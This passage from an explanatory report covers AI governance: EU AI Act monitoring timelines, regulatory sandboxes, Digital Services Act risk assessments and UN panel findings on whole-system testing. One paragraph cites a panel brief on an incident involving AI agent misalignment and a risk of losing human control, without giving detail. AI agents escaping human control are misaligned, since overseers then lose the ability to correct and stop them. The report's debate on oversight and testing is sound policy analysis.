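Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a high-risk system's lifetime, according to Standard Intelligence's guide *Post market monitoring*. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A separate article requires reports of serious incidents.

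These rules were due to begin applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, partly because technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
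| Systems built into products under EU product-safety law (Annex I, section A) | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15(4) follows these dates, but it is less certain that Article 72 does. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same dates for high-risk obligations in general. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as applying to most of the duties in Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. This may matter little in practice, because Article 72 monitoring is meant to check compliance with Chapter III requirements that do not yet apply.

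The same regulation requires each member state to have a regulatory *sandbox* by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. In a sandbox, companies can test AI under official supervision before release, including in real-world conditions. Such tests could reveal interference between users, but they run for a limited time, so they suit fast feedback loops better than slow ones.

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks from their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Platforms must consider how their recommendation systems contribute and take reasonable steps to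 reduce the risks. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year.

The Act does not prescribe a method for measuring feedback loops. A platform could base its assessment on small user trials, despite their weaknesses, unless the auditor or the European Commission objected.

### The UN panel on assuring whole systems

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess the evidence on AI. The panel's preliminary report (2026) states that evaluators must test the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model. The responses it lists to the weaknesses of benchmarks include tests in which the AI takes actions and measurement after release.

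The panel also describes obstacles to testing and monitoring. Realistic test environments cost more than question-and-answer tests, and few organisations have invested enough in them. Developers have no common standard for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy. They also cannot see how people use models that anyone can download and run.

In the naming game, a tester could in principle have found much of the group's bias by testing a single agent. The report's claim that tests of single agents cannot detect risks that emerge among many is therefore slightly too strong.

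In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes panel member Qinghua Lu calling for "system-level assurance, covering both the AI itself and the system around it". The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. This is a good reason to share incident reports, although the brief reviews options without recommending any.

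Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats the incident mainly as a failure to align the model, when it was a failure of the company's oversight. The press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, which partly answers their objection. But it calls the way developers train agents the "more insidious and grave concern", so they are right about the emphasis. Testing whole systems would be worthwhile on either view, because it covers both the agents' behaviour and the company's controls.

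### Whether whole-system tests are practical

A developer could object that such tests never end, because there is always another user group, rival product or year to include, and that a company that waits for all of them will lose to one that doesn't. Rare harms support this objection. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the harm affects whole towns or markets, there may not be enough of them in the world for such a trial.

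The route company can test particular loops without a model of the whole economy, and decide beforehand when to stop. It could expand the app in steps and stop as soon as the town's average journey no longer improves, which would happen when 25% of drivers use it. Hazard analysis can identify the loops to test, and the company can begin with those that could do the most damage before anyone reacted.

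The speed of a feedback loop is less of a problem if a company expands a system's use only as it gathers evidence. Loops between agents or trading programs can play out within hours, so the company can test them before release. For slower loops, it can release the product gradually, keep a holdout group without it, and make sure the release can be reversed. This still takes time and money, and a firm under pressure may skip it unless its competitors face the same rules.

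The objection is strongest for changes that are slow and hard to reverse, such as a profession's loss of skill. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments either act on too little evidence or wait for more and risk intervening too late. A holdout can supply some of that evidence while the change is under way, but only if somebody sets it up before everyone switches to the new system.
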